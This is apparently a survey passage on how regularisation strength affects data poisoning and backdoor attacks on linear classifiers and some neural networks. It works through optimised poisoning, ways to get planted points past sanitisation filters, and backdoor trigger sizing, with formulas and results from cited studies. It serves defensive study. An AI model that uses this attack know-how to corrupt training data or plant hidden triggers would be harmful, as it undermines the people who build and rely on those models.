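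A mean is robust to random label errors. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the average of yx keeps its direction in expectation and shrinks to 60% of its length. Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that a strong L2 penalty protects most standard classifiers against such errors. Without one, random label errors can make the best linear classifier under a given loss no better than guessing. The same researchers cite a proof by Long and Servedio that, for any loss in a broad convex class that includes the logistic loss, this happens on some linearly separable data at any error rate above zero.

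With enough data, random label flips don't move the boundary learned with the squared loss, even though this loss is very sensitive to distant points. The solution is a linear function of the labels, so the flips shrink the weights and the offset by the same factor. A loss can therefore resist random flips and still be vulnerable to planted points.

Robustness to random label flips can conflict with protection against evasion. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that a loss ℓ has a strong form of this robustness only if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same for every margin m. Frank and Niles-Weed's condition for consistency under evasion requires that sum to be smaller at some margin than at zero, so no loss can meet both conditions.

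An attacker who chooses where to put the points can do much more damage to a mean. Suppose the average of yx has length 1, and the attacker replaces a typical 10% of the emails in each class with points at distance 9 in the opposite direction. The new average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and at any greater distance it points the wrong way. With 1% of the emails, the attacker needs a distance of 99 to bring the average to 0.

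A check on distance from the class centre alone would not catch planted points at distance 9, because ordinary inputs also lie about that far away when there are 81 independent features of variance 1. The attacker can be so effective because the planted emails all point the same way, so their effects add up, while the genuine emails point in many directions and mostly cancel out.

Weakening the penalty doesn't help against this attack. When the weights and offset are zero, every margin is zero, so the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is ℓ′(0) times the average of yx. If the attacker has cancelled that average and the classes are balanced, the whole gradient is zero, and for a convex loss this point must be the minimum. The hinge, logistic, squared and exponential losses therefore all give weights of zero at every positive λ. In this example, none of them can have an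 angular breakdown point above 10%, and at small values of λ, an attacker who searches for the most damaging points may need fewer points.

With a bounded loss, the classifier can avoid being misled by the planted emails, but only if the penalty is not too strong. In a one-dimensional version of the example, yx = 1 for 90% of the emails and yx = −9 for the planted 10%. Under the ramp loss with λ = 0.1, the objective has its lowest value, 0.15, at w = 1, where the classifier gets every genuine email right and the planted ones contribute nothing to the gradient. The objective also has a local minimum of 0.90 at w = −1/9, where the classifier fits the planted emails and gets every genuine one wrong. An optimiser that starts at a negative w may stay at this minimum.

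At λ = 10, the two minima are equally deep, with a value of 0.96 at w = 0.09 and w = −0.09. The strong penalty keeps every margin below 1, so fitting the planted emails lowers the loss as much as fitting the genuine ones. If the attacker moves the planted emails from distance 9 to distance 10, the wrong minimum becomes the deeper one.

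## Optimised poisoning and the strength of the penalty

The previous section's examples placed the planted points where they kept the arithmetic simple. A serious attacker would search for the positions that do the most damage once the designer retrains on the points. Of the studies that ran such searches, one found that a stronger penalty (a larger λ) limits the damage, and another found that it can make the damage worse.

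### The two-level problem

The attacker picks a set of planted emails to maximise V(w), the average loss on clean emails that they want the filter to get wrong. The designer's optimiser sets the weights w by minimising the usual training objective over all N emails, clean and planted, so the attacker cannot set them directly. The problem is therefore bilevel, and to evaluate a candidate set the attacker has to work out which weights it would produce.

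Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines in this way in 2012. As Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) recount in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, they calculated how the loss on held-out data changes as a planted point moves, and moved the point uphill step by step. For a planted point x with label y and margin m, the chain rule gives the gradient

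∇ₓV = −(1/N) [ℓ′(m) y v + ℓ″(m) (v·x) w], with v = H⁻¹∇V(w)

where H is the curvature matrix from the influence formula. The penalty adds λ to every curvature in H, so a larger λ shortens v, and the attacker gains less from each small move.

The loss affects the attacker's gradient through its slope and curvature at the planted point. Under the hinge loss, both are zero when the margin m exceeds 1, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction. Under the ramp loss, both are also zero when the margin is negative. Attackers often start from a genuine email with its label flipped. The margin of such a point is usually negative, so a gradient search against the ramp loss may never move from it. This makes a damaging point harder to find, but it doesn't prove that none exists. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) avoid the flat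 parts of the hinge loss by searching with a smooth approximation, δ ln(1 + e^((1 − m)/δ)) for a small δ.

They also describe a much faster method, which starts from the weights. The attacker first picks decoy weights that do badly on test emails but still fit the clean training data fairly well. They then look for planted points that make the decoy weights the minimum of the training objective. With w fixed, the stationarity condition becomes a direct constraint on the planted points:

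(1 − τ) g_clean(w) + τ g_planted(w) + λw = 0

Here τ is the poisoned fraction, and the two g terms are the average gradients of the loss on clean and planted emails. Against a support vector machine that detects spam, this method raised the test error to 17% in 27 seconds, while the gradient search took 286 minutes.

In this condition, the planted term is no longer than τR if the slope of the loss is at most 1 and every input has length at most R. The attacker therefore can't reach any w for which (1 − τ) g_clean(w) + λw is longer than τR. When w points the wrong way, the clean emails and the penalty both lengthen this sum, and a larger λ lengthens it more. But if the offset is zero, predictions depend only on the direction of w, so the attacker can aim for a shorter w in the same direction, which makes λw small again.

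### The best attack on the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, the classes have means ±μ = ±(1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01. Suppose the attacker can plant points up to a distance of 3 from the origin. They put half of them at z with label +1 and half at −z with label −1, which keeps the offset at zero. For the squared loss with a factor of ½, the weights then point along

B(μ + κz), with B = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ and κ = t(1 + μ·Bμ − μ·Bz) / (1 + t(z·Bz − μ·Bz))

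where Σ is the matrix of the two variances and t is the weight of the planted points relative to the clean data. The table gives the accuracy on clean data when the attacker knows λ and chooses the most damaging z for it.

| λ | No attack | t = 0.3% | t = 1% | t = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 89.3% | 82.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 82.9% |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 89.9% | 87.3% | 83.5% |
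| 1 | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 84.4% |
| Very large | 85.1% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

Up to t = 1%, the classifier without a penalty remains the most accurate even after the attack, although it loses more accuracy than the classifiers with λ = 0.1 or above. At t = 3%, the ranking reverses. By then the attacker has pushed the unpenalised classifier's weight on the second feature to about zero, so it relies almost entirely on the first feature, which gives 84.1% accuracy on its own. Strongly penalised classifiers lose less because they hardly used the second feature before the attack.

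At t = 3%, a very strong penalty cuts the accuracy lost to poisoning from 16 percentage points to less than half a point, but it raises the final accuracy by only two points. A large λ therefore looks much more beneficial when judged by the loss of accuracy than by the final accuracy.

### How hard the worst attack is to certify

A search that finds a damaging attack may miss a more damaging one. Costa and colleagues tried to rule this out for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. With a positive λ, the designer's training problem has a single minimum, so they could replace it with its stationarity condition. The result is a single optimisation problem over the weights and the planted features, but it is not convex and can have many local maxima.

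A global solver handles such a problem by dividing the possible values into regions. It calculates an upper limit on the damage in each region and discards any region whose limit is below the best attack found so far. For this it needs finite ranges for the variables, and the penalty provides one for the weights. With weights of zero, the average logistic loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Costa and colleagues use the convexity of the loss to show that the average loss at the trained weights plus λ‖w‖² can't exceed this. Whatever the attacker plants,

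‖w‖ ≤ √(0.69/λ)

With λ = 0.01, the weights are never longer than 8.3. Without a penalty, there is no such limit.

They also rewrote the problem so that its only non-convex parts are products of two bounded variables. They tested both versions on eight datasets, with planted points equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the clean training set. Each version ran with two sets of variable ranges, which made 128 runs of an hour each, and none proved that an attack was the worst possible.

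The rewritten version gave much tighter limits. On a breast cancer dataset with 5% planted points, the best attack found raised the total loss on the clean training data to 45.6. The rewritten version showed that no attack could raise it above 73.8, so an undiscovered attack might still cause up to 62% more loss than the best one found. The original version could not improve on the limit of 149 that a simple formula gives.

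On the Spambase email dataset, the gap was only 6%, mainly because the attack had left the filter with little predictive ability. The average clean loss had reached 0.66, close to the 0.69 of a filter with all its weights set to zero.

Finding a damaging attack was far easier than proving that it was the worst possible. A local search took less than a second on seven of the eight datasets. With 5% planted points, the attacks it found lowered test accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on the breast cancer data, 13 on the forged banknote data and 26 on Spambase. Experiments that rely on such a search therefore give only a lower limit on the damage, and a larger λ may seem to help just because the search did worse against it.

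Other recent work ran into the same difficulty. According to Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025) could find provably optimal attacks on ridge regression only for toy examples, and otherwise used a faster approximate method. Şuvak and colleagues (2026) found stronger attacks on linear regression than an earlier algorithm had.

Costa and colleagues kept λ at 1 throughout, so their results do not show which λ is best. They add λ‖w‖² to the summed loss, which makes this a weak penalty for large datasets. With 5% planted points, it is equivalent to a λ in the averaged form of about 0.03 for the smallest dataset (64 clean training points) and 0.0014 for Spambase (1,380). A larger λ would narrow the range of the weights, and therefore of the planted points' scores, so it may be easier to certify the worst attack against a strongly penalised classifier.

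### Feature selection with a fixed penalty

The pessimistic view of regularisation comes largely from *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and Brown, 2018, first published in 2015). They attacked the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net on a malware detection task. Poisoning less than 5% of the training data made the lasso's choice of features almost random. According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the L2 penalty held up slightly better than the other two in these experiments, but all three methods were very vulnerable. λ stayed the same however much poison the attacker added.

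The L1 penalty's stationarity condition helps explain the lasso's result. A feature gets a non-zero weight only if the data pull on that weight with a strength of at least λ. Suppose λ = 0.1, the features lie between 0 and 1, and the loss has a slope of at most 1 in size. If 5% of the training points are planted, they can add up to 0.05 to the pull on a feature. Any unselected feature with a clean pull above about 0.053 can then cross the threshold, at least before the other weights adjust. A single planted point can contain many such features, so the attacker can get them selected together. The lasso uses the squared loss, whose slope can be steeper, so the planted points can add more than 0.05.

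Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later measured the same instability in logistic regression on images. They compared the pixels with the largest weights before and after an attack, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for random ones. For example, the index is 0.49 if two sets of 20 pixels out of 784 share 10. The index fell as the share of poisoned data grew, but it fell less with regularisation. With a large λ, the L2 penalty kept the selection more stable than the L1 penalty did.

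### When a stronger penalty hurts the designer

Koh and colleagues studied designers who filter their training data before using it. They tested five filters, one at a time, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. Three of them are easy to describe:

- The distance filter removes points far from the mean of their class.
- The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class means.
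- The loss filter first trains a classifier on everything and removes the points with the highest loss.

The other two look for points far from their nearest neighbours or far from the main directions of variation.

The attacker can get past the nearest-neighbour filter by planting many copies of the same point, because the copies are one another's neighbours. In principle, repeating points does not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for support vector machines and logistic regression, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any weights that a more varied set could, provided that each class's permitted points form a convex set and the attacker can use fractional copies.

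Koh and colleagues ran their main test of λ on the Enron spam dataset, which has 4,137 training emails, each represented by 5,116 word counts. A support vector machine with λ = 0.09, chosen by validation on clean data, had a test error of 3%. Adding 3% poisoned emails raised the error to between 18% and 24%, depending on the attack, even when the designer used the best filter against poison. The researchers then kept the poisoned emails fixed and retrained the classifier with λ between 0.009 and 0.9.

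Attacks against the distance filter generally caused more error as λ rose. The filter uses only the points' positions, so it removed the same points at every λ, and the extra errors came entirely from retraining. At λ = 0.009, the gradient-based attack caused an error below 10%, but another attack caused 22%. Koh and colleagues conclude that their attacks don't work by exploiting overfitting, since a stronger penalty would then have reduced the damage. They suggest that a strongly penalised classifier can't fit both the clean and the planted emails, so it misclassifies some of the clean ones.

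In a small example of this, 90% of the training data is clean, with spam at (1, 0) and legitimate mail at (−1, 0). The attacker plants the other 10%, half at (−10, 10) labelled as spam and half at (10, −10) labelled as legitimate. The second feature is 0 in all the clean mail, so a large weight on it doesn't affect how that mail is classified.

| λ | Weights under the hinge loss | Clean emails |
|---|---|---|
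| 0.1 | (1, 1.1) | All correct |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.50) | All correct |
| 10 | (−0.005, 0.095) | All wrong |

With a weak penalty, the classifier fits the planted points by using the second feature, without changing its weight on the first. A strong penalty keeps the weight on the second feature too small for this, so the planted points push the weight on the first feature below zero.

But an attacker who expects a weak penalty wouldn't use these points. If they plant the points at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) instead, the classifier can't use the second feature to fit them, and it misclassifies every clean email at any λ. The table and the Enron experiment each compare penalties against one fixed attack, so neither shows what the best attack on a weakly penalised classifier could achieve.

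A larger λ can help the loss filter remove planted emails, because emails that fit well at λ = 0.09 may have a high loss when the designer trains with a stronger penalty. One attack, however, at first became more effective as λ rose above 0.09. Koh and colleagues suspect that this was because it had used only planted emails with a particularly low loss under the decoy weights, so their loss could rise somewhat without the filter removing them.

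They advise attackers to prepare for a weaker penalty than they expect, and suggest that designers might want a smaller λ than they would otherwise use. The advice to designers depends on the filter, since those who rely on the loss filter may have a reason to choose a larger λ instead.

### Choosing λ on trusted data

In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments, the designer responds to the attack by adjusting λ, using a small set of trusted examples and picking the value that gives the lowest loss on them. The attacker knows the trusted set too, and chooses planted points to maximise the same loss:

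minimise over λ, maximise over planted points: average loss of w on the trusted data

As before, w is learned from the clean and planted points together. The attacker now has to find points that do damage even after the designer has adjusted λ.

In an initial two-dimensional example with 16 training points per class, a single planted point greatly moved the boundary of logistic regression without a penalty, but shifted it only slightly with a strong L2 penalty. The best penalty strength, λ, was largest when the planted point lay where it could most harm the unpenalised classifier.

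The main experiments used three pairs of image classes: handwritten 0s and 8s, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. Each training set had 5,000 images. The trusted set had 500 images, or 1,000 for the aeroplanes and frogs. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35%, with images whose labels they had flipped and whose pixels they could set to any valid value. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting λ for logistic regression and averaged the results over ten random splits.

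| Choice of λ | Without an attack | Under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low error | Large increase |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low error | Large increase |
| Large and fixed | Higher error, especially for aeroplanes and frogs | Moderate increase |
| Chosen on trusted data | Low error | Moderate increase |

The λ chosen on trusted data rose with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off. Choosing λ this way therefore gave the designer most of the protection of a large λ without losing accuracy when there was no attack. The L1 and L2 penalties reduced the damage by similar amounts.

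The large fixed penalties had a weight of 1,000 for the first two pairs and 10,000 for the third under L2. The step sizes suggest that these weights are so large because the penalty is added to the summed loss rather than the average loss. If so, a weight of 1,000 would correspond to a λ of about 0.2 in the averaged form, and 10,000 to about 2.

Trusted data matter because ordinary cross-validation also tests each λ on poisoned examples. Suppose 10% of the held-out emails are planted. With one value of λ, the classifier gets every genuine email right and every planted one wrong, for an apparent error of 10%. With another, it fits all the planted emails but gets 8% of the genuine ones wrong, for an apparent error of only 7.2%, so cross-validation picks the second value. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also make this argument, but their comparison used cross-validation on clean data, so they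 did not measure how much harm tuning on poisoned data would do.

A small trusted set also limits how precisely the designer can choose λ. If the true error is 5%, the error measured on 500 emails has a standard error of about one percentage point, although comparing all values of λ on the same emails removes some of this noise. A larger trusted set also helped the attacker find planted points that would do damage on new data, so it was not always better for the designer. With λ chosen on trusted data, a smaller trusted set led to lower test errors for the digits and the clothing, but higher ones for the aeroplanes and frogs.

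They repeated the test on neural networks with two hidden layers and found that the penalty reduced the damage more than it had for logistic regression. They attribute this to the attacker having more freedom to shape the boundary of a flexible model. When each layer had its own λ, the values for the later layers rose faster at first, which suggests that the attack mainly changed those layers. Under the strongest attacks, the effect was more even across the layers.

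### Class separation and the permitted region

The same share of poison does far more damage on some datasets than on others. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran several of the strongest known attacks on six datasets and a filtered version of one of them, with 3% poison and no filter against the attack. The table shows the results for linear support vector machines on five of them. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. The table shows it divided by the spread of scores within a class in one column, and by the range of scores that the attacker's permitted points can have in the other.

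| Dataset | Clean error | Increase under attack | Separation / spread | Separation / permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

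Low clean error did not mean resistance to poisoning. When Suya and colleagues removed the emails closest to the boundary from the Enron data, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised the error by 33 percentage points. The two ratios track the damage much better than clean error does. This is only a correlation across a few datasets, although a further test that varied one factor at a time on the 1s and 7s also supported it.

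They also prove an upper limit on the damage. Take any classifier that fits the clean data well. The designer's optimiser could always choose it, so the poisoned classifier can't have a higher value of the training objective. For the hinge loss, which is at least 1 on every misclassified input, the error on clean data is therefore at most

clean objective + t × (largest loss of a permitted planted point)

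where the clean objective includes the penalty and, strictly, the last term does too. If the clean objective is 0.05 and no permitted point can have a margin below −5, the largest hinge loss is 6. With t = 3% and a small penalty, the error is then at most about 23%. If the attacker can reach a margin of −50, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

This is one way a data filter helps. When Suya and colleagues protected the Enron data with the distance and slab filters, the ratio of separation to permitted range rose from 0.01 to 0.11, and poisoning raised the error by 25.6 points instead of 31.9. The filters left the ratio of separation to spread almost unchanged.

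A penalty, by contrast, can improve one ratio and worsen the other. In the two-feature example with planted points up to a distance of 3, going from no penalty to a very strong one raises the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.08 to 0.34 but lowers the ratio of separation to spread from 4.5 to 2.1. Suya and colleagues' exact theory does not cover this trade-off because it assumes a single feature whose weight is either 1 or −1, so λ has no role.

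### Why the studies disagree

The two studies that varied λ differ in several ways at once.

| | Koh and colleagues | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Spam | Three pairs of image classes |
| Poison | 3% | Up to 35% |
| Data filter | Yes | No |
| Attack recomputed for each λ | No | Yes |
| λ chosen on trusted data | No | In one of four settings |
| Effect of a larger λ under attack | More errors with the distance filter | Fewer errors |

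Trusted data can't explain the opposite effects of λ, because a large fixed λ limited the damage in the image experiments without any trusted data. The designer needed the trusted set only to decide when to use a large λ. But trusted data do account for much of the contrast with Xiao and colleagues' results. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose λ on clean data and then kept it fixed, as Xiao and colleagues did, they also found a large increase in error.

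The attacker's knowledge explains part of the disagreement. Koh and colleagues built their attacks for λ = 0.09, so an attacker who knew the true λ could have done at least as much damage at the other values. The error below 10% at λ = 0.009 therefore probably makes a weak penalty look safer than it is, especially as another attack caused 22% error there. But the attacker's use of the wrong λ can't explain the higher errors above λ = 0.09, because knowing the true value could only have let the attacker raise them further. Some of that rise may not come from poisoning, since a very strong penalty can also reduce accuracy on clean data.

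The distance filter removes the same emails at every λ, so it can't produce the trend by itself, but it does affect which emails the attacker plants. In the image experiments, the attacker only had to keep pixel values within the valid range and could use points that a filter would have removed. A strong penalty may protect better against such extreme points than against planted emails that resemble ordinary ones, but neither study compared the two.

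The data and the strength of the attack may matter more. Enron has by far the lowest ratios in Suya and colleagues' table, while pairs of digits are among the hardest datasets to poison. In the two-feature example, a weak penalty also works better when there is little poison, and a strong one when there is more. This is consistent with the spam experiment, where the share of poison was 3%, and with the image experiments, where λ rose with the strength of the attack. Testing this explanation would require varying λ and the share of poison on the same dataset, with and without a filter, and recomputing the attack each time.

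## Backdoors and the strength of the penalty

In the earlier backdoor example, the attacker gets spam containing an odd string into the training set labelled as legitimate. The filter can learn a weight on that string without changing its decisions on emails that don't contain it. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to move the boundary for ordinary mail, and the designer can see the damage on trusted data. A backdoor may leave the error on trusted data almost unchanged, so tuning on that data, which helped in the previous section, gives the designer little reason to raise λ.

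A linear filter learns the backdoor only if it gives the string a large enough weight, and the penalty discourages large weights. Suppose a fraction τ = 1% of the training emails contain the string once. Their other words give them a score of 3, but they are labelled legitimate, so their margin is −3 and their hinge loss is 4. A weight of −u on the string lowers each of these losses by u, up to u = 4, and adds λu²/2 to the penalty. If the other weights stay the same, the best u is τ/λ, up to a maximum of 4. At λ = 0.0025, u is 4, and the string lowers a score of 3 to −1. At λ = 0.01, u is only 1, so the score falls to 2 and the backdoor fails.

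The attacker can make up for this with a larger trigger, because doubling the trigger's size offsets a penalty four times as strong. If the string appears twice in each email, the best weight at λ = 0.01 doubles to −2. The spam email also contains the string twice, so its score falls by 4 and it gets through.

### How fast a classifier learns a backdoor

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by introducing the poison gradually. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a factor β and raised β from 0 (no poisoning) to 1. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on test inputs with the trigger, computed against the attacker's chosen label, as β increases. The faster the curve drops, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor.

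They summarise the curve by its slope at β = 0, which the influence formula gives without retraining on poisoned data. They rescale the slope to lie between −1 and 1 using −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ), where L is the loss on the triggered inputs. A slope of −1 becomes 0.5 and a slope of −10 becomes 0.94. A value near 0 means that the poison hardly affects the classifier.

The experiments tested linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. Each classifier was trained on 1,500 images to distinguish two classes and tested on 500. Three pairs of classes came from each of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Imagenette (larger photographs). For the photographs, the classifiers used features from a pretrained neural network. The trigger was a patch in the lower right corner for MNIST (3 × 3 pixels)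 and CIFAR-10 (8 × 8 pixels), and a faint pattern over the whole image for Imagenette. In most tests the attacker altered 10% of the training images.

Each class had its own trigger, because a linear classifier cannot learn to swap two classes in response to a single trigger. Adding the same patch to any image shifts the score by the same amount in the same direction, so it can turn 7s into 1s or 1s into 7s, but not both.

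A smaller λ, a larger share of poison and a larger or more visible trigger all made the curves steeper. The loss on clean images stayed almost constant for the more flexible classifiers, so they learned the backdoor without losing accuracy. Strongly regularised classifiers generally learned it slowly. Cinà and colleagues found settings with high clean accuracy at which the backdoor mostly failed, but doubling the side of the patch left fewer of them. They advise designers to regularise as much as they can while accepting a small loss of accuracy. (One sentence in the paper places weakly regularised linear classifiers among the safe settings, which contradicts this advice and the curves, so it is probably a slip.)

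The journal version, *Backdoor learning curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024), gives λ as 1/C with a summed loss, so its values are divided by the 1,500 training images to match the averaged form used here. For logistic regression on the digits, the curves compare λ values of 10 and 0.01, which become about 0.007 and 0.000007.

With a Gaussian kernel, the safest settings combined a large λ with a wide kernel. This may be because the trigger is small. A 3 × 3 patch changes the squared distance between two digits by at most 9. At the widest kernel tested on the digits (σ ≈ 45), removing the patch from an image lowers its similarity to the poisoned images by at most 0.4%, compared with up to 36% at the narrowest (σ ≈ 4.5). A classifier with a wide kernel therefore needs large coefficients to react to the patch, which a strong penalty prevents.

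### A model in which the penalty helps the attacker

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, model ridge classification and reach a different conclusion. Each input consists of independent standard normal features. Half the inputs are labelled +1 and half −1, and the labels are unrelated to the features. The attacker takes a fraction τ of the training set, all from the −1 class, adds a trigger of size s in a fixed direction to each input, and changes the labels to +1. The attack's success rate is the share of new inputs with the trigger that the classifier labels +1, which is 50% without poisoning.

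Granziol and Flynn find that more regularisation tends to make the backdoor more effective when the ratio of features to examples is c = 0.013, as in MNIST, and about 1% of the examples are poisoned. However, the relation between λ and the backdoor's success is not always monotonic in this model.

A short calculation reproduces this. For the squared loss with a factor of ½, the weight along the trigger direction is the average of label times feature, divided by the average squared feature plus λ. The poisoned examples raise the first average from 0 to sτ and the second from 1 to 1 + s²τ, so the trigger's weight is

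sτ / (1 + λ + s²τ)

The other features correlate with the label only by chance, each by about 1/√n, and the vector of their weights has a length of about √c/(1 + λ). The trigger shifts the score by s times the trigger's weight, and the attack succeeds if this shift is larger than the random part of the score. The table shows the result for s = 3, τ = 1% and c = 0.013.

| λ | Trigger's weight | Length of the other weights | Shift divided by spread of scores | Success |
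|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.114 | 0.70 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.057 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Very large | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.76 | 78% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 halves the noise but divides the trigger's weight by only 1.92, because the poisoned examples slightly increase the variation along the trigger direction, and ridge shrinks weights less along directions with more variation. The effect is small, and even an infinitely strong penalty adds only two percentage points.

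The published formula for the average score of a triggered input gives twice the value of the one used here. Its proof drops the sum over the original labels because the classes are balanced, but the poisoned examples all come from the −1 class, so their original labels do not cancel. The error is clear when there is no penalty and the trigger is very large. The score of a triggered input should then approach its training label of 1, but the published formula gives 2. Using that formula would raise the success rate to about 92% at λ = 0 and 93% at λ = 1, which greatly overstates the attack's success but does not reverse the effect of λ.

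The model also shows that the backdoor learning slope can make a classifier look more resistant when the attack actually succeeds slightly more often. Here the derivative of the loss at β = 0 is about −s²τ/(1 + λ), which goes from −0.09 to −0.045 as λ rises from 0 to 1. The loss changes more slowly because the weights have become shorter. Cinà and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on the slope alone, because they also trained classifiers on the poisoned data and counted how often the trigger worked.

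### Adding a real difference between the classes

In Granziol and Flynn's model, the backdoor is the only thing a classifier can learn. Its clean accuracy is 50% at every λ, and the trigger has no legitimate evidence to overcome. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the two classes different means, ±μ, and derives exact formulas for the squared loss. These formulas also lack the extra factor of 2.

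The next table uses them to compare the two cases, again with s = 3 and c = 0.013. In the case with a class difference, each mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint, and success is the share of triggered −1 inputs that the classifier labels +1.

| λ | No class difference, τ = 1% | No class difference, τ = 10% | Class difference, τ = 1% | Class difference, τ = 10% | Clean accuracy in the last case |
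|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 99.3% | 5.5% | 59% | 94% |
| 1 | 77% | 99.6% | 3.8% | 40% | 96% |
| Very large | 78% | 99.7% | 2.6% | 8% | 97.5% |

When the classes really differ, a stronger penalty makes the backdoor much less effective. At τ = 1%, the attack barely works at any λ, because even the best classifier mislabels 2.3% of inputs that have no trigger.

The stationarity condition explains the reversal. Under the squared loss, each training example counts in proportion to 1 − m, where m is its margin. When the classes differ and there is no penalty, the classifier fits most clean examples well, and at τ = 10% their average value of 1 − m is 0.30. The poisoned examples are harder to fit because they look like one class but carry the label of the other. Their average is 0.90, so each counts about three times as much as a clean one. As λ grows, all the margins approach zero, and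 poisoned and clean examples come to count almost equally.

When the classes don't differ, the clean labels are unpredictable, and the clean examples average about 1 at every λ. The classifier can learn to fit only the poisoned examples. At τ = 1%, these average 0.92 without a penalty and approach 1 as λ grows, so the penalty slightly increases their share of the total.

Granziol and Flynn's result also depends on every feature having the same variance. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for the squared loss, the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which the data vary least, which is also where the penalty matters most. Suppose the variance along the trigger is 0.01 instead of 1, and the attacker uses a smaller trigger, s = 1, with 1% poison. With the same class difference as before, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, while clean accuracy stays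 between 97% and 98%. Even with no class difference, the same increase cuts the success rate from almost 100% to 79%.

The pessimistic prediction thus needs both assumptions, and neither fits the digit experiments. Handwritten 7s and 1s are easy to tell apart, and the pixels in the corner where Cinà and colleagues put their patch are almost always black. Both facts favour a strong penalty. But the penalty often reduces clean accuracy more than these calculations suggest. They give the direction that separates the classes the same variance as the other ordinary features, so shrinking the weights does not reduce clean accuracy, although it did in the two-feature example.

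An attacker who expects a strong penalty can adjust the trigger. Flynn and colleagues show that, for a fixed test trigger, strengthening the training trigger helps only up to a point. Beyond that point, a small weight fits the poisoned examples, and this weight has less effect on the weaker test trigger. The same happens with the logistic loss, whose slope approaches zero as the poisoned examples' margins grow. In the case with a class difference and 10% poison, a training trigger of size 3.3 produces the largest weight at λ = 0, and one of size 4.6 does so at λ = 1. If the test trigger stays at 3, switching to the stronger training trigger at λ = 1 raises the attack's success rate only from 40% to 44%.

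### Neural networks

Work on neural networks mostly treats regularisation as a defence. *Mithridates* (2023) compares a backdoor to a small subpopulation of the training data and argues that even basic measures, such as changing the learning rate or stopping early, keep a network from overfitting to it. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies networks that many participants train jointly without pooling their data. It argues that weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step much as an L2 penalty does, impedes backdoors by suppressing large changes in the parameters. That argument has a gap, because in the ridge model the trigger's weight can shrink while the attack works just as well.

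Cinà and colleagues varied the length of training instead of λ. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks on all ten Imagenette classes.

| Network | Passes over the data | Success, 5% poison | Success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 88% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 89% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 10 | 72% | 94% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 50 | 81% | 95% | 98.8% |

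Shorter training reduced backdoor success by about ten percentage points at 5% poisoning, but by only about one point at 15%. The backdoor learning slope was of little use because its estimate closest to β = 0 was above 0.99 for every network, although success ranged from 42% to 95%.

Granziol and Flynn report the opposite effect for weight decay. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, less weight decay made the backdoor less effective at normal learning rates and low levels of poison. They regard this as consistent with their ridge model, but that model is a doubtful explanation because the CIFAR-10 classes do differ.

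The learning rate may be a better means of controlling the backdoor than weight decay. With 0.1% poison, lowering it from 0.03 to 0.01 cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 2% and reduced clean accuracy by four points. Networks of this kind usually contain normalisation layers, which make the output insensitive to the overall size of the weights before them. Shrinking those weights then mainly makes each training step larger relative to them, much like raising the learning rate. Less weight decay could therefore weaken the backdoor by slowing training, which would not happen in a linear classifier trained to its minimum.

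## The same models under direct and transferred attacks

Most experiments so far tested one kind of attack, usually by an attacker who knows the trained classifier. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis and colleagues ran both evasion and poisoning attacks against the same families of classifiers, each with a weak and a strong penalty. They also tested an attacker who knows neither the classifier nor its training data and cannot query it. This attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, prepares the attack against that model and hopes it transfers to the target.

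### Three measures of transfer

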